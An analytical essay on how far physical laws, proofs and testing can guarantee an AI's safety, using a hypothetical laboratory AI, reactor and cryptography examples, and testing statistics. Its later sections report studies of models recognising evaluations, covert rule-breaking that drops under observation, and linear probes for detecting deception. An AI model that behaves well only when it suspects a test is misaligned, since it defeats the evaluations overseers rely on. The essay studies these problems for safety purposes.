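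Claims of physical impossibility often confuse a law, a model of a device, and the device itself. Suppose a tray of samples slides back and forth on a spring. Conservation of energy is a law. The equation for the tray's motion is a model, which an engineer derived from the laws by ignoring friction and treating the spring as perfectly elastic. The real tray may have a rusty spring, or a technician may have attached something to it. The model can therefore be wrong even though the law is true, and even a model that fits the design may not describe what the workshop built.

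### Limits that hold without simulation

One objection to Omohundro was that nobody can calculate the behaviour of a complex system far into the future. He replied that simulation is only one way to prove something about a system, and gave the example of a harmonic oscillator, of which the tray is a simple case. Its model is

ma = −kx,

where m is the tray's mass, a its acceleration, x its distance from the resting point, and k the stiffness of the spring. If v is the tray's speed, its total energy is

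E = ½mv² + ½kx².

The energy E changes at the rate v(ma + kx), which is always zero because ma = −kx. The energy of motion, ½mv², is never negative, so ½kx² cannot exceed E, and the tray cannot move farther than √(2E/k) from its resting point.

If the spring's stiffness is 200 newtons per metre and the tray starts with 1 joule of energy, the tray will never move more than 10 centimetres from its resting point. The owner can therefore know, without simulating the motion, that the tray won't hit a rack of glass vials 15 centimetres away.

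The AI might control a motor that pushes the tray. The energy is then no longer constant, but if the motor can deliver at most half a watt, the energy cannot rise by more than half a joule per second. Reaching the vials takes 2.25 joules, so the AI has to add 1.25 joules, which takes at least 2.5 seconds. A switch that permanently cuts the motor's power after two seconds protects the vials against every strategy the AI might try, including ones nobody has thought of. No programme of testing could cover all of those strategies. But the argument holds only if the motor is limited to half a watt, the switch works, and nothing else can push the tray.

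The speed of light sets another useful limit. No signal travels faster than about 300,000 kilometres per second, so a message between the laboratory and a data centre 3,000 kilometres away takes at least 10 milliseconds. If a valve in the laboratory closes within 5 milliseconds of a leak, it will have closed before news of the leak can reach an AI in that data centre. This limits only how fast the AI can react. It could still have sabotaged the valve the day before, or left a program on a computer in the building.

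Young, who argued that any specification of harm is incomplete, proposes a framework in which physical means enforce safety limits whatever state the software is in. The half-watt motor fits this framework, since we have to trust only the motor, a spring and a switch, not the AI's code.

### Harms that no law describes

The vials are easy to protect because the danger to them depends on distance and energy, which physics describes with exact laws. But no law of physics contains a term for deception or harm. A true sentence and a false one can travel along the same wire at the same voltages, so the laws of electromagnetism can't be used to tell them apart.

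To rule out pathogens by physical law, the owner would first have to find a physical requirement that all pathogens share. All viruses need phosphorus, because every unit of DNA or RNA contains an atom of it. Chemical reactions neither create nor destroy atoms, so a chemical laboratory with no phosphorus in it cannot make a virus.

The condition is correct but useless. A genome of 30,000 units, about the length of a coronavirus's, contains roughly 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ grams of phosphorus. Nobody could certify that a building contained less than that, and a biology laboratory needs far more for harmless work because all living cells contain phosphorus. A dangerous virus and a harmless one can consist of the same elements in almost the same amounts but with the atoms arranged differently, and physical laws permit both arrangements.

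Physical limits are therefore most useful against harms that require a large amount of something measurable, such as heat or momentum. To guard against the harm she most fears, the owner would still need biologists to tell her which arrangements are dangerous. An AI that harms people by lying to them needs even fewer unusual materials.

### How well physicists know the laws

Dickson, whose objections to world models came up earlier, wrote that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Omohundro answered that we do have one for fundamental physics, and cited the physicist Sean Carroll.

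Carroll's paper *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* (2021) concerns the Core Theory, which combines the Standard Model of particle physics with Einstein's general relativity. The everyday world supervenes on this theory if nothing in that world could be different without a difference in the particles and forces the theory describes. Carroll concludes that physicists completely know the laws underlying everyday life, including biology, chemistry and technology, though he does not claim that physics is nearly finished.

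Carroll's argument starts from effective field theory, which describes what happens below a certain energy without requiring knowledge of what happens above it. Such a theory specifies the range in which it applies. Newton's theory of gravity had no such built-in limit, so its success with the planets didn't indicate where it would fail. Once experiments have confirmed an effective theory within a range, he argues, we can be confident that it will stay accurate there.

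Physicists measure particle energies in electronvolts (eV), the energy an electron gains from one volt. Chemical bonds involve less than 10 eV, and everyday life stays below about 10⁹ eV. Experiments have tested the Core Theory up to about 10¹¹ eV, roughly a hundred times higher. Undiscovered particles may well exist, but they must be too heavy, too short-lived or too weakly interacting to affect ordinary matter noticeably. In quantum field theory, any particle that had such an effect could also be produced by colliding ordinary matter, and experimenters would have found it.

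*Quantum General Relativity and Effective Field Theory* (2022) supports the starting point. It treats the whole Core Theory, which has about 26 adjustable numbers, as an effective theory valid at ordinary energies, and finds that even gravity can be treated this way.

*Spacetime emergence* (2024), a philosophical paper, questions what justifies describing the Core Theory as valid within a low-energy range. When physicists have a larger quantum field theory, they can derive the smaller one from it and show where it applies. They have no larger theory for the Core Theory, so they assume that some unspecified quantum field theory underlies it. If that assumption is wrong, the Core Theory's built-in limits may not be where Carroll puts them, and his confidence then depends more on the experimental record than on the theory's structure. Carroll himself discusses loopholes and considers an airtight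 proof of his claim essentially impossible.

One of Omohundro's critics pointed out a more concrete problem, which is that cosmic rays (fast particles from space) bring very high energies into everyday life. Omohundro agreed that a few are extreme, but replied that these are rare and that an adversary would find them extremely hard to produce. In 1991 a detector recorded one at 3.2 × 10²⁰ eV, billions of times above the tested range. Carroll classes cosmic rays as astrophysics, which puts them outside his claim, but they can still strike an owner's computers. However, the most violent collisions happen high in the atmosphere, and mostly familiar particles reach the ground. Engineers can measure how often these particles cause errors in a memory chip without knowing what happened in the collisions above.

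The same critic doubted that anyone knows what the Core Theory predicts about ordinary objects, because the calculations are impossibly large, and asked who would notice if it were wrong about turbulence or about how water freezes under pressure. Another participant, who had worked on molecular simulation, gave the best answer. Two very different measurements of the number that sets the strength of electromagnetism agree to about one part in 10⁸, like two measurements of the distance from Boston to San Francisco that differ by 4 centimetres. It is very hard to invent a new effect that would change how a bucket of water behaves without also showing up in such precise measurements of single atoms.

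This makes an error in the fundamental theory unlikely to matter in the laboratory, but the calculations are still missing. Supercomputer simulations that start from quarks could handle about two protons or neutrons, while an oxygen nucleus contains sixteen in total. Engineers make useful predictions through a series of approximations, checking them against measurements at each level. The participant who defended the Core Theory probably agreed with the critics about formal verification and wanted only to establish that the theory is right about water.

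The critic's remaining objection is that Newton's gravity looked fine, and its errors looked like noise until Einstein's theory revealed a pattern in them. But the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported in 1859 that Mercury's orbit was shifting slightly faster than Newton's theory predicted, more than fifty years before Einstein explained it. People blamed an undiscovered planet. Omohundro may be right that physicists would treat any failure of the Core Theory at ordinary energies as front-page news, but the Mercury case suggests that they could mistake a failure for something else.

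### A reactor that shut itself down

Engineers have built dangerous machines that rely on physics for their safety. Argonne National Laboratory's Experimental Breeder Reactor II (EBR-II), in Idaho, produced 62.5 megawatts of heat and about 20 megawatts of electricity. It used metal fuel in a pool of liquid sodium. When such a core heats up, it expands. The fuel atoms move farther apart, more neutrons escape without splitting another atom, and the chain reaction slows, which reduces the reactor's power.

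On 3 April 1986, operators disabled the shutdown systems and, with the reactor at full power, switched off the cooling pumps. Temperatures peaked after about 90 seconds. According to Idaho National Laboratory, power and temperature fell within minutes to a safe level that the reactor could maintain. The same day, the operators also cut off the plant's normal route for removing heat, again from full power.

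Planchon, Golden and colleagues report in *Results and Implications of the EBR-II Inherent Safety Demonstration Tests* that natural processes, mainly thermal expansion, shut the reactor down in both tests, with no automatic shutdown and no action by the operators. Neither the core nor the plant was damaged. About 60 visitors watched, according to *Demonstration of passive safety features in EBR-II*.

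This is as close as engineering comes to Tegmark's idea. Nobody had to trust the operators or the control software, because the metal would have expanded whatever they did. But the protection also depended on EBR-II's particular fuel and how it was arranged. The same laws applied at Chernobyl, where a reactor exploded 23 days later, as Till (1987) pointed out when contrasting the two events in *The Integral Fast Reactor*. In Chernobyl's design, steam bubbles in the cooling water increased the power instead of reducing it.

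The engineers also checked the arrangement by experiment, planning about 50 tests of how the reactor loses heat. *Loss-of-flow-without-scram tests in Experimental Breeder Reactor-II* describes a series from May 1985, almost a year before the famous tests, in which they stopped the coolant flow at reduced power. The lower power kept temperatures well below the point at which the fuel and its metal casing would react to form a liquid. The team tried full power only after the results agreed well with computer predictions.

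The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that the researchers claimed the design made a meltdown impossible. The journal version of the results, *Results and implications of the Experimental Breeder Reactor II inherent safety demonstration*, concludes more cautiously that the tests and analysis showed the approach to be feasible. The newspaper also noted that the prototype had only 2% of the capacity of many commercial reactors. An Argonne scientist said the results would carry over to larger reactors, but that would need separate evidence, because a larger core loses a smaller share of its neutrons through its surface.

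The two demonstrations also concerned a loss of cooling. At the time, the engineers were still working on a control strategy for accidents in which the power surges. An AI in charge of the control rods could try to cause such an accident, and its owner could not predict the outcome from the tests of 3 April.

### Secret keys from quantum physics

Quantum key distribution (QKD) is a way for two people, whom cryptographers call Alice and Bob, to agree on a secret key while an eavesdropper, Eve, controls the line between them. Most encryption today relies on the assumption that Eve cannot solve certain mathematical problems quickly, whereas QKD relies on her being subject to quantum mechanics.

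In the best-known version, Alice sends Bob single photons, particles of light, and encodes each bit of the key in a photon's polarisation, the direction in which its electric field vibrates. For each photon, she randomly chooses an encoding that uses either vertical and horizontal polarisation or the two diagonals. Bob also chooses at random which of the two encodings to use when measuring each photon. Afterwards they announce which encoding they used for each photon and keep only the bits for which their choices matched.

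Suppose Eve measures every photon and sends Bob a replacement. She doesn't know which encoding Alice used, so half the time she picks the wrong one. Her measurement then destroys the original polarisation, and Bob gets the wrong bit in half of those cases. On average, a quarter of the bits that Alice and Bob keep will disagree. If they compare 100 of them, the chance that they find no errors is (3/4)¹⁰⁰, or about 3 in 10 trillion.

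This calculation covers only one way to eavesdrop. *Security in quantum cryptography* (Portmann and Renner, 2021) explains that experiments cannot prove secrecy because there are infinitely many eavesdropping strategies to test. But a proof can cover every strategy that quantum mechanics allows, even if Eve has unlimited computing power. The owner would like this kind of guarantee about her AI.

The proof requires quantum mechanics to be correct and complete. If photons carried some further property that the theory leaves out, Eve might read the key from it without disturbing anything. Portmann and Renner cite a result that largely rules this out. If experimenters can choose their measurements freely, no theory can predict the outcomes better than quantum mechanics does. Cryptography has to assume this freedom anyway.

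The proof also requires a correct description of the equipment. A light source that sometimes emits two identical photons instead of one gives Eve an extra one to measure. If the description leaves this out, Portmann and Renner warn, the security statement is vacuous. *Hacking commercial quantum cryptography systems by tailored bright illumination* (2010) demonstrated a similar mismatch in the light detectors of two commercial systems. The detectors did not behave as the proof's model assumed, so an outsider could take full control of them even though the quantum mechanics behind the proof still held.

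According to *Quantum Advantage in Cryptography* (2022), quantum key distribution could still be expected to be secure if physicists had to revise quantum theory slightly, but it becomes effectively insecure if the equipment deviates from what the proof assumes. Physicists therefore try to make their proofs tolerate faulty equipment. *Quantum key distribution with imperfectly isolated devices* (2024) presents a proof that needs only an upper limit on how far the transmitted signals depart from the ideal, much as the incubator's proof needed only a limit on draughts. Device-independent methods go further and drop much of the description of the devices. Every version still assumes an authenticated channel, which lets Alice and Bob check that they are talking to each other, according to *A Critical Analysis of Deployed Use Cases for Quantum Key Distribution* (2025).

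Bernstein (2018) raised a deeper objection in *Is the security of quantum cryptography guaranteed by the laws of physics?* He argued that a real guarantee would need a theorem of the form "given these laws and these physical actions by Alice and Bob, the key is secret", and that the published proofs contain no description of the physical actions. Alice's equipment contains ordinary electronics, and by the laws of electromagnetism every electric current affects its surroundings. Eve could record faint radio signals with a huge array of receivers and work out the key years later. Bernstein had no experimental evidence that this would succeed, but he argued that nobody had shown that the laws of physics prevent it, and that the advertised guarantee came from a simplified model.

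Renes and Renner (2020), in *Are quantum cryptographic security claims vacuous?*, conceded that they had no counterargument if all the equipment obeyed purely classical laws. In quantum mechanics, however, information cannot leak from a device without disturbing it. If a user can control the equipment so accurately that almost no disturbance occurs, almost nothing leaks. They cite designs that should in principle allow such control, but leave the question of whether real devices fit the physical models to experiment.

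Their reply refutes the claim that secrecy is impossible in principle. But a customer still can't tell from it whether the box she has bought meets the condition, which was a large part of Bernstein's complaint. The US National Security Agency does not recommend quantum key distribution for national security systems unless several limitations are overcome (*Quantum key distribution and quantum key cryptography*). Four European security authorities, ANSSI, BSI, NLNCSA and the Swedish Armed Forces, see practical use for it only in niche cases (*Position Paper on Quantum Key Distribution*).

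Physics does not supply every guarantee people hope for, either. In 1984 Charles Bennett and Gilles Brassard proposed quantum methods for key distribution and for bit commitment, which would let someone fix a choice in secret and reveal it later, without being able to change it in between. *The black paper of quantum cryptography* (2009) describes how later research confirmed that quantum key distribution can be secure but showed that unconditionally secure bit commitment is impossible.

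### When memory cells broke the rules

The Rowhammer attack exposed the same kind of gap in ordinary computers. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, a web page that accompanies Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the attack to explain why they do not ask for proof. An engineer could use a computer's circuit diagram and the theoretical behaviour of transistors to prove that a program never changes a certain memory cell, because it never writes to that cell. But if the program changes the cells on either side rapidly enough, the electrical disturbance can alter the one between them.

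The attack breaks no physical law. Electromagnetism makes it possible, and the fault lies in a circuit model that treats neighbouring cells as independent. The proof would have failed under a model that included the disturbance. Computer designers need the simpler model because nobody could design a processor while tracking every electric field in it, but an attacker may be able to use anything the model leaves out.

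This matters for the provably compliant hardware in Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, which has to keep secret keys safe from programs running nearby. Now that Rowhammer is known, the hardware's designers could add spacing or error detection to guard against it. They would also have to show that no other physical effect puts the keys at risk. That requires either an argument covering all such effects or a reason to believe their list of them is complete.

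### Whether a law is a separate source of confidence

In each of these cases, someone deduced a conclusion from a physical law and a description of a device. The law is therefore a premise rather than a third kind of assurance beside proof and testing, and the conclusion is only as secure as the description. The law differs from the other premises in having more evidence to support it.

Suppose the owner is 99.9999% sure of conservation of energy, 99% sure that her engineer's model of the tray includes everything relevant, and 95% sure that the real equipment matches the model, given that everything else is right. Multiplying these gives an overall confidence of about 94%. Checking whether someone has fitted a stronger motor could raise that by several percentage points, while absolute certainty about the law would raise it by less than 0.0001 percentage points.

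No one can be absolutely certain of a physical law, because people infer it from past observations and apply it to cases they have not observed. Any set of observations also fits other rules that agree with the accepted law so far but differ from it somewhere else. More observations add to the log-odds that the law is true but never make them infinite. Bernstein gives the example of Newton's law of gravitation, which scientists once called a law and now regard as a first approximation. A guarantee that depends on physics therefore cannot meet the strict form of the certainty-based standard, even if the mathematics and the device are flawless.

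Newton's example is also reassuring, because an approximate law is enough for most purposes. If energy were conserved only to within one part in a million, the tray could travel 10.000005 centimetres instead of 10, and the vials would be just as safe. The owner needs the law to hold only approximately, and only in her building for as long as the laboratory operates.

A very capable AI might still discover physics that nobody knows. Omohundro takes this possibility seriously and would use current theory to calculate how much time and energy an AI would need to leave the tested range. He also wants systems that can detect such attempts and that engineers can update when the theory changes. The Large Hadron Collider, which explores energies above the range Carroll treats as tested, needs 27 kilometres of superconducting magnets, and the owner would notice if her AI tried to acquire equipment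 on that scale. She would be much less likely to notice a program that reads and writes ordinary memory in an unusual pattern.

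## What testing can show, and how much of it would be needed

Physical laws and descriptions of equipment both rest on observation. The philosopher David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that no number of observations can prove anything about an unobserved case, because any argument that the future will resemble the past already assumes that it will.

Engineers who test a machine accept this assumption. If the tests are a fair sample of later use, they can calculate how much confidence in the machine's safety a run of successes justifies. Testing can support claims of moderate safety, but showing that a dangerous machine is as safe as people want would take more testing than anyone can do.

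### The rule of three

Suppose the laboratory's owner gives her AI n trial tasks and it completes all of them without a failure. Let p be its chance of failing on any one task, and assume that this chance is the same every time and that the tasks are independent. The chance of n successes in a row is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is large, a clean record is unlikely. She can therefore ask how large p could be before a record this clean had less than a 5% chance of happening. The limit is the value of p for which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

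n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np is about 3 and

p ≈ 3/n.

If an AI completes n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The bound is about 1% after 300 trials without a failure, and about 0.1% after 3,000. A 99% upper bound would be about 4.6/n.

The rule also works for time. After t hours without a failure, the bound is about 3/t failures per hour. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) report in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that the most quoted target for civil airliners is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. To demonstrate that by testing alone, engineers would need about three billion failure-free hours, or some 340,000 years.

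A target of one failure in a billion hours is reasonable, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

The owner's target was a chance of less than one in a million per year that her AI makes a pathogen. To support that by testing, she would need three million years of operation in which it never made one. A thousand identical laboratories running at once would take three thousand years to accumulate that record.

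### Attempts to shorten the wait

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, considers a target ten times as strict, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure in each ten-hour mission. A system that just meets this target fails on average once in ten billion hours. Seeing one failure would take about 1.14 million years when testing one copy, or 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once.

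They then considered whether engineers could manage with less testing, for example by extrapolating from debugging. Programmers find a fault, fix it and test again, and the failure rate usually falls with each fix. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after its first fix and on fewer than 0.1% after its sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes. But programmers must find each fault before they can fix it, and at ten inputs a second the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years to appear.

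Littlewood and Strigini found similar diminishing returns in the testing of a military-style command and control system. By the 40th failure, the total testing time was 22 times the average time then expected before the next failure. By the 130th, it was 70 times the average time then expected. Faults that cause frequent failures turn up first, so the remaining ones are the hardest to find. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

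Another method is to have separate teams write three versions of the same program. The system uses the majority output, so it fails only if at least two versions are wrong at once. If each version fails once in a million runs, independently of the others, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson that tested the assumption of independence with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

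One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others, so if one team gets an input wrong, the next team is more likely to get it wrong too. An owner who used several AI models to check one another would face the same problem, especially if the models were trained on much the same data.

Engineers could not use testing to establish that the two versions in a redundant system fail independently. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, both versions would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If the true figure were once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure, and the engineers could easily conclude that their system was a thousand times safer than it was.

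A manufacturer's record is weaker evidence still. Suppose a company has built n safe systems by the same method and no unsafe ones, and that the owner began with no opinion about the method. By a standard formula, the chance that the next system is safe is

(n + 1)/(n + 2).

After ten successes out of ten, the formula gives about 92%. It also assumes that the new product is similar to the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity for software.

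The one exception is devices that act rarely, such as emergency shutdown systems, which may be testable to a very high standard. The amount of testing needed depends on how many decisions a system makes, not on how many hours it runs. Butler and Finelli's target requires over a million years of testing for a system that decides something ten times a second. For a system that makes one decision a day, it requires about 16 months if testers can run each decision in a tenth of a second.

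Faster computers have made this kind of testing easier. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011), a look back at their earlier paper, observes that other doubts then become more important, such as whether the simulated surroundings are right and whether the program that marks the results can be trusted. The laboratory AI would gain less from speed, because its decisions depend on what happened in earlier experiments, and faster computers do not make cells grow faster. Simulating the cells would save time, but the test would then depend on a world model, as a proof does.

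Engineering standards have not solved this problem. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that *IEC 61508*, an international safety standard, highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding class of software, while recognising that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Littlewood and Strigini called it astonishing that users of the standard still could not agree on what following it shows about a system's reliability.

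### Three hundred million miles

*Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research organisation, applies this arithmetic to how far driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles Americans drove. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was no higher. At the time of the paper, Google's fleet of 55 vehicles had driven about 1.3 million miles.

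Measuring the death rate takes much more driving than putting an upper limit on it. To estimate the rate to within 20%, researchers would need to observe about 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 400 years to cover that distance. In the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, one participant accepted the calculation but asked why there should be only 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour a day, 250 days a year, it would take 14 years.

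The objection was a good one, because fleets have grown quickly. Waymo, which began as Google's project, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. In October, Alphabet's chief executive said the total had passed 300 million, according to 观点新媒体's *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里* (2026). Tesla claims ten million miles for its robotaxis, but Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, could not establish whether this includes miles with a human supervisor.

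Waymo has therefore driven farther than Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but their figure applies only to a fleet with no deaths. A single death raises it to about 435 million, and somebody has to decide which deaths to count. If a speeding driver hits a stationary robotaxi, a resulting death may not be evidence of how the robotaxi drives. In September 2026, Waymo still did not have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*.

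Whether testing can be finished before release also matters. In an abstract quoted in Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers*, Kalra and Paddock called it impossible for the fleets of their day to demonstrate safety on the road before consumers could use the cars. Waymo accumulated most of its miles after opening its service to the public. Society could tolerate this because a car crash harms few people at a time. The laboratory's owner cannot collect evidence about pathogens by installing her AI in thousands of laboratories and observing the results.

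### From clean runs to a credence

The rule of three gives a 95% confidence bound on an AI's failure rate. The 95% means that the method would give a wrong bound at most 5% of the time, not that this AI has a 95% probability of being within the bound. To get that second kind of probability, a credence, the owner has to start with a credence from before the tests and update it on the results.

Suppose she thinks it equally likely that the AI is perfect and that it has a fault that makes it fail once in 1,000 runs. She then observes 5,000 runs without a failure. A perfect AI would certainly produce this record. The chance that the faulty one would do so is 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.0067. By Bayes's rule,

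P(perfect | clean runs) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.0067) ≈ 0.993.

Her credence rises from 50% to about 99.3%. A perfect AI is about 150 times more likely than the faulty one to produce the clean record, so the record provides about 22 dB of evidence.

Now suppose the fault appears only outside tests. A faulty AI would then be as certain to produce 5,000 clean runs as a perfect one. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the runs provide 0 dB of evidence. Her credence stays at 50%, and another five million clean runs wouldn't change it.

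The table shows how much depends on what she believes about the fault. In each row, she starts with 50% credence that the AI is perfect.

| If the AI has a fault | Credence in "perfect" after 5,000 clean runs |
|---|---|
| It fails once in 1,000 runs, in tests and in use | 99.3% |
| It fails once in 1,000,000 runs, in tests and in use | 50.1% |
| It fails once in 1,000 runs, but there is a 10% chance that it never does so in tests | 90.4% |
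| It never fails in tests | 50% |

More testing would eventually help in the second row. In the third, it cannot raise her credence above 91%, because the tests give no evidence about whether there is a hidden fault. To go higher, she needs a different kind of evidence, such as reasons to think the tests resemble real use.

Real faults can have any failure rate, not just the one she happens to consider. Littlewood and Strigini worked out the case of an observer who starts in near-complete ignorance of the rate. If a system has run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for at least t more is

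t₀/(t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, but only about a 0.1% chance of lasting another million. An observer would have to see a billion hours without a failure before giving it an even chance of lasting another billion. An engineer who claims more than this after a short test must be basing the extra confidence on something other than the test, and Littlewood and Strigini want to see the grounds for it.

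Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues likewise hold, in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011), that people can rarely be certain of a safety claim and should treat their confidence in it formally. A claim such as "less than one failure in a million hours" is incomplete unless the engineer also states how sure they are of it. By 2011, Littlewood and Strigini also favoured separately estimating the probability that software is perfect, because good practice in removing bugs is more direct evidence that none remain than it is of any particular failure rate.

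They also rejected the common reading that their work sets one numerical limit on what anyone can claim for software. The limit for a few lines of code in a nuclear protection system is very different from the limit for a national air traffic network. An AI that can plan experiments is closer to the harder case, the air traffic network.

### Why an AI is harder to test than a machine part

A steel beam is easy to test because its behaviour is continuous. If it holds ten tonnes, it will also hold nine, so engineers can test it with more weight than it will ever carry. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software usually doesn't behave this way. It fails on specific combinations of events that aren't obvious, and engineers often can't identify anything like weight that they could increase in a test. An AI that plans a hundred difficult experiments correctly may still get an easy one wrong.

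Conditions in use can also differ from those in testing. Waymo bases its published comparison with human drivers on surface streets, and analysts have noted that the cars in the data keep to urban roads the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). In November 2026, California suspended Waymo's driverless service on freeways after its cars had repeatedly driven into restricted areas, including a construction zone, according to SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up*. A long record in cities had not shown how the cars would respond to roadworks on a freeway. Another message titled *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* says that an overall failure rate leaves out risk hot-spots, the situations in which danger is concentrated.

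The people who design tests may not know which conditions matter. The engineer Philip Koopman, whose blog posts on driverless cars include *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021), gives a hypothetical example. A car's software has learned from a coincidence in its training data to use shirt colour to predict whether pedestrians will step into the road. The testers vary the pedestrians' size and the weather but do not think to vary shirt colour, so they miss the flaw and believe they have covered every case.

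A car can also pass a test for the wrong reason. It may avoid a pedestrian because it detected her, or because a partly random route planner happened to choose a path that missed her. Both count as a pass, but only detection is a reason to expect success next time. Koopman also warns of systems that learn to pass a fixed set of tests, as a student might memorise the answers.

Someone must also recognise a failure when it happens. In the laboratory, a "clean run" is one in which nobody noticed a pathogen. If the AI made a new virus that the screening equipment did not detect, the run would count as a success, and each further unnoticed failure would make the record look better.

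*Science of Safe AI* (Alur, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025), the report of a workshop for the US National Science Foundation, lists similar weaknesses and adds that testers lack good measures of coverage. Testers of ordinary software can at least record which lines of code have run, but there is no accepted measure of how much of a neural network's possible behaviour the tests have explored.

Evidence about one version of a model also may not apply to the next. Even repairing a fault can introduce a new one, and Littlewood and Strigini observe that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make a system. If the owner's supplier replaces the model every month, she has about 730 hours with each version. By the rule of three, a month without failures supports an upper bound of only one failure in about 240 hours. A thousand laboratories using the same model could pool their failure-free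 records and lower the bound to one in about 240,000 hours, but they would also share any fault the model had.

Testers may be wrong about even the basic facts of their own set-up. In 2026, AI developers disclosed that in some evaluations they had wrongly assumed AI agents were isolated from outside systems.

### When a model recognises a test

Unlike a beam, a language model can respond to being tested. Its ability to tell a test from real use is called evaluation awareness. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the owner's situation moves from the top row of the table towards the bottom row.

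Joe Needham and colleagues measured this ability in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They asked models to judge whether each of 1,000 prompts and transcripts, drawn from 61 datasets, came from an evaluation or from real use. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, which means that, given one random transcript of each kind, it would rate the evaluation as more likely to be a test 83% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and the human baseline was 0.92. Both people and models did better on transcripts of an AI agent using tools over several steps than on ordinary conversation. The laboratory AI would be an agent of this sort.

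A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, though it need not. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Bronson Schoen and colleagues, from OpenAI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, trained OpenAI's model o3 to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules. Across 26 evaluations unlike the training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. However, the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be under evaluation, and further experiments indicated that this awareness reduced covert behaviour and that its absence increased it. The rate in ordinary use could therefore be higher than 0.4%.

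In the system card released with Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), Anthropic reported that in about 13% of the model's conversations with an automated auditor, the model said it suspected it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal activity associated with recognising tests, the model misbehaved more often in some cases. The 13% counts only suspicions that the model put into words, and the experiments with hints showed that models' written reasoning often omits things that affected their answers.

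These figures describe models from 2025, and the problem does not seem to be fading. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by a group of experts, concluded that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

The owner can estimate how much this weakens her evidence. Suppose a faulty AI recognises 90% of her tests and never fails in those, but fails once in every 1,000 other runs. Only about 500 of her 5,000 clean runs then count as evidence, and her credence that the AI is perfect rises from 50% to 62% instead of 99.3%. She could make up for the lost runs by doing ten times as many tests if the AI still failed to recognise a tenth of them, but no number of tests would be enough if it recognised them all.

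### Looking inside the model

Mechanistic interpretability might help, because it examines a model's internal activity as well as its behaviour. The Claude Sonnet 4.5 experiment suggests that if a model behaved well only because it had recognised a test, its internal activity might still show signs of this.

Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tried to detect dishonesty in this way in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). A linear probe is a simple formula that multiplies the numbers inside a network by fixed weights and adds up the results. They trained probes on the internal activity of Meta's model Llama 3.3 70B, using examples of honest and dishonest responses, and then tested them on more realistic cases of deception. When set to flag 1% of ordinary, harmless chat responses, the probes flagged between 95% and 99% of the deceptive responses.

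If the same rates held in the laboratory, silence from the probe would be good evidence of honesty. The probe would be about 20 to 99 times more likely to stay silent on an honest response than on a deceptive one, which is 13 to 20 dB of evidence. If deception were rare, though, most alarms would be false. With one deceptive response in 10,000, the probe would catch at least 95 of the 100 deceptions in a million responses and raise about 10,000 false alarms. Somebody would have to investigate every alarm, though only about one in a hundred would be genuine.

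The rates came from testing. To learn how often the probe misses a deception, the researchers needed responses that they already knew to be deceptive, so they set up situations in which the model would deceive. These tests don't show whether the probe works equally well on a deception that arises in some other way, or in a different model, because nobody has observed those cases. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues judged the probe's performance insufficient for a robust defence.

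Interpretability therefore still has Hume's problem, but it changes what the owner has to assume. An ordinary test requires her to assume that the AI behaves in use as it does in tests, while a probe requires her to assume that deception looks the same inside the model in tests and in use. The second assumption could hold where the first fails, so the probe is worth having even though its error rate is far too high for certainty.

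### What a test can find that a proof cannot

Testing examines the real system, whereas a proof, as Littlewood and Strigini put it, applies to a formal description of the product and its surroundings. When the owner tests the incubator, she tests the actual heater, chip, compiler and door, along with the effects of any draughts the engineers left out of their world model.

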